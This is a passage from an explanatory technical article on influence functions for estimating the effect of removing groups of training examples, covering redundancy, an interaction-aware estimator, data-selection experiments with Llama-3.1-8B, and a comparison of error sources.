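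Redundancy affects the sizes of the estimates more than their order if all the groups are similarly redundant. This may be why Koh, Ang and colleagues' estimates for convex models ranked groups well even though most were too small. But the order can change if some groups are more redundant than others. Suppose a second weight has the same penalty and depends on a single training example with the same form of loss. Removing that example changes its weight by −0.5, and the influence estimate is −0.25. The estimates therefore rank the lone example above the pair of duplicates (−0.25 against −0.22), although removing the pair has the larger effect (−0.67 against −0.5).

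### An estimator with interactions

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds a term for interactions between examples. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ̂), so that uᵢ/N is the predicted shift in the weights from removing example i, and let u be the sum of uᵢ over the group. If f is the test loss and H_f its Hessian, the estimated effect of removing the group is

(1/N) ∇fᵀu + (1/(2N²)) uᵀH_f u.

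The first term is the usual sum of influence scores. The second expands into one term, uᵢᵀH_f uⱼ, for each pair of examples in the group. A pair's term is positive if removing one example would change the model in a similar way to removing the other, and negative if the two changes would oppose each other. In logistic regression, two similar inputs usually have a positive term if they share a label and a negative one if they don't. Similar examples with different labels are complementary because together they indicate where the decision boundary lies.

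The interaction term corrects only part of the error. In the model with two copies, let the test loss be ½(w − 1)². Removing both copies raises this loss by 0.444. The usual sum predicts an increase of 0.074, or 0.099 with the interaction term. Most of the error remains because the predicted shift in w is only a third of the actual one, and the interaction term is calculated from that predicted shift. With the correct shift, the formula would be exact in this example.

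The method did much better than this in practice. The researchers tested it on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a ResNet-9, and retrained from scratch without each group. They chose groups of similar examples, for which sums of scores tend to fail. The sums predicted the ranking of the groups well on MNIST but barely predicted it on the harder tasks. The interaction term gave the highest Spearman correlation in every case, with gains of up to 0.67. Adding an earlier second-order correction for the shift in the weights either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially. The group-curvature correction by Choi and colleagues also adjusts the predicted shift, but they tested it against the proximal Bregman response function, not retraining from scratch.

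Redundancy also matters when people use influence scores to choose training data. For each of seven tasks, the researchers fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence scores gave an average test score of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for random selection. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 19.4 and 46.8. Choosing examples one at a time, with the interaction term penalising those similar to the ones already chosen, raised the average to 66.9 and the GSM8K score to 52.7. In smaller tests on MNIST, the examples with the highest individual scores came mostly from a few classes, so a network trained on them had few examples of the other classes to learn from.

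### How much each error contributes

The studies attribute the shortfall to different errors. The table gives the most direct comparison for each one.

| Error | Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature approximation | EK-FAC and ASTRA, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 0.25 and 0.6 |
| Ignored training history | Influence scores and SOURCE, FashionMNIST, ten networks | 0.45 and 0.53 |
| Linearisation | MAGIC, 1% of CIFAR-10 removed | 0.96, where 1 is perfect |
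| Additivity | Sum of scores with and without interactions, similar groups | Gain of up to 0.67 |

These figures can't be added up because they come from different networks and benchmarks. The curvature and additivity figures are the largest gains reported, not typical ones. ASTRA's gain was smaller for fully connected networks, and some of the gain attributed to training history in the FashionMNIST comparison probably comes from damping.

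Errors from linearisation and additivity overlap, since a linear estimate for a group is always the sum of the estimates for its members. MAGIC's summed estimates were nearly perfect for random groups with 1% of the data, which are unlikely to contain every copy of a redundant example. Summed estimates fail for groups of similar examples, such as a set of poisoned images. The accuracy of a linear estimate therefore depends on which examples are removed as well as how many.

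None of the comparisons fully explains why the best averaged influence scores reach an LDS of only about 0.6. Those tests remove half of the data, and MAGIC's accuracy had already declined when 20% was removed, so linearisation error could explain much of the remaining gap. Removing 1% instead would reduce that error but make the noise larger relative to the effect being measured. For a perfect predictor to score 0.9 on CIFAR-10, each subset would need about 1,500 seeds, compared with 15 when half of the data is removed.
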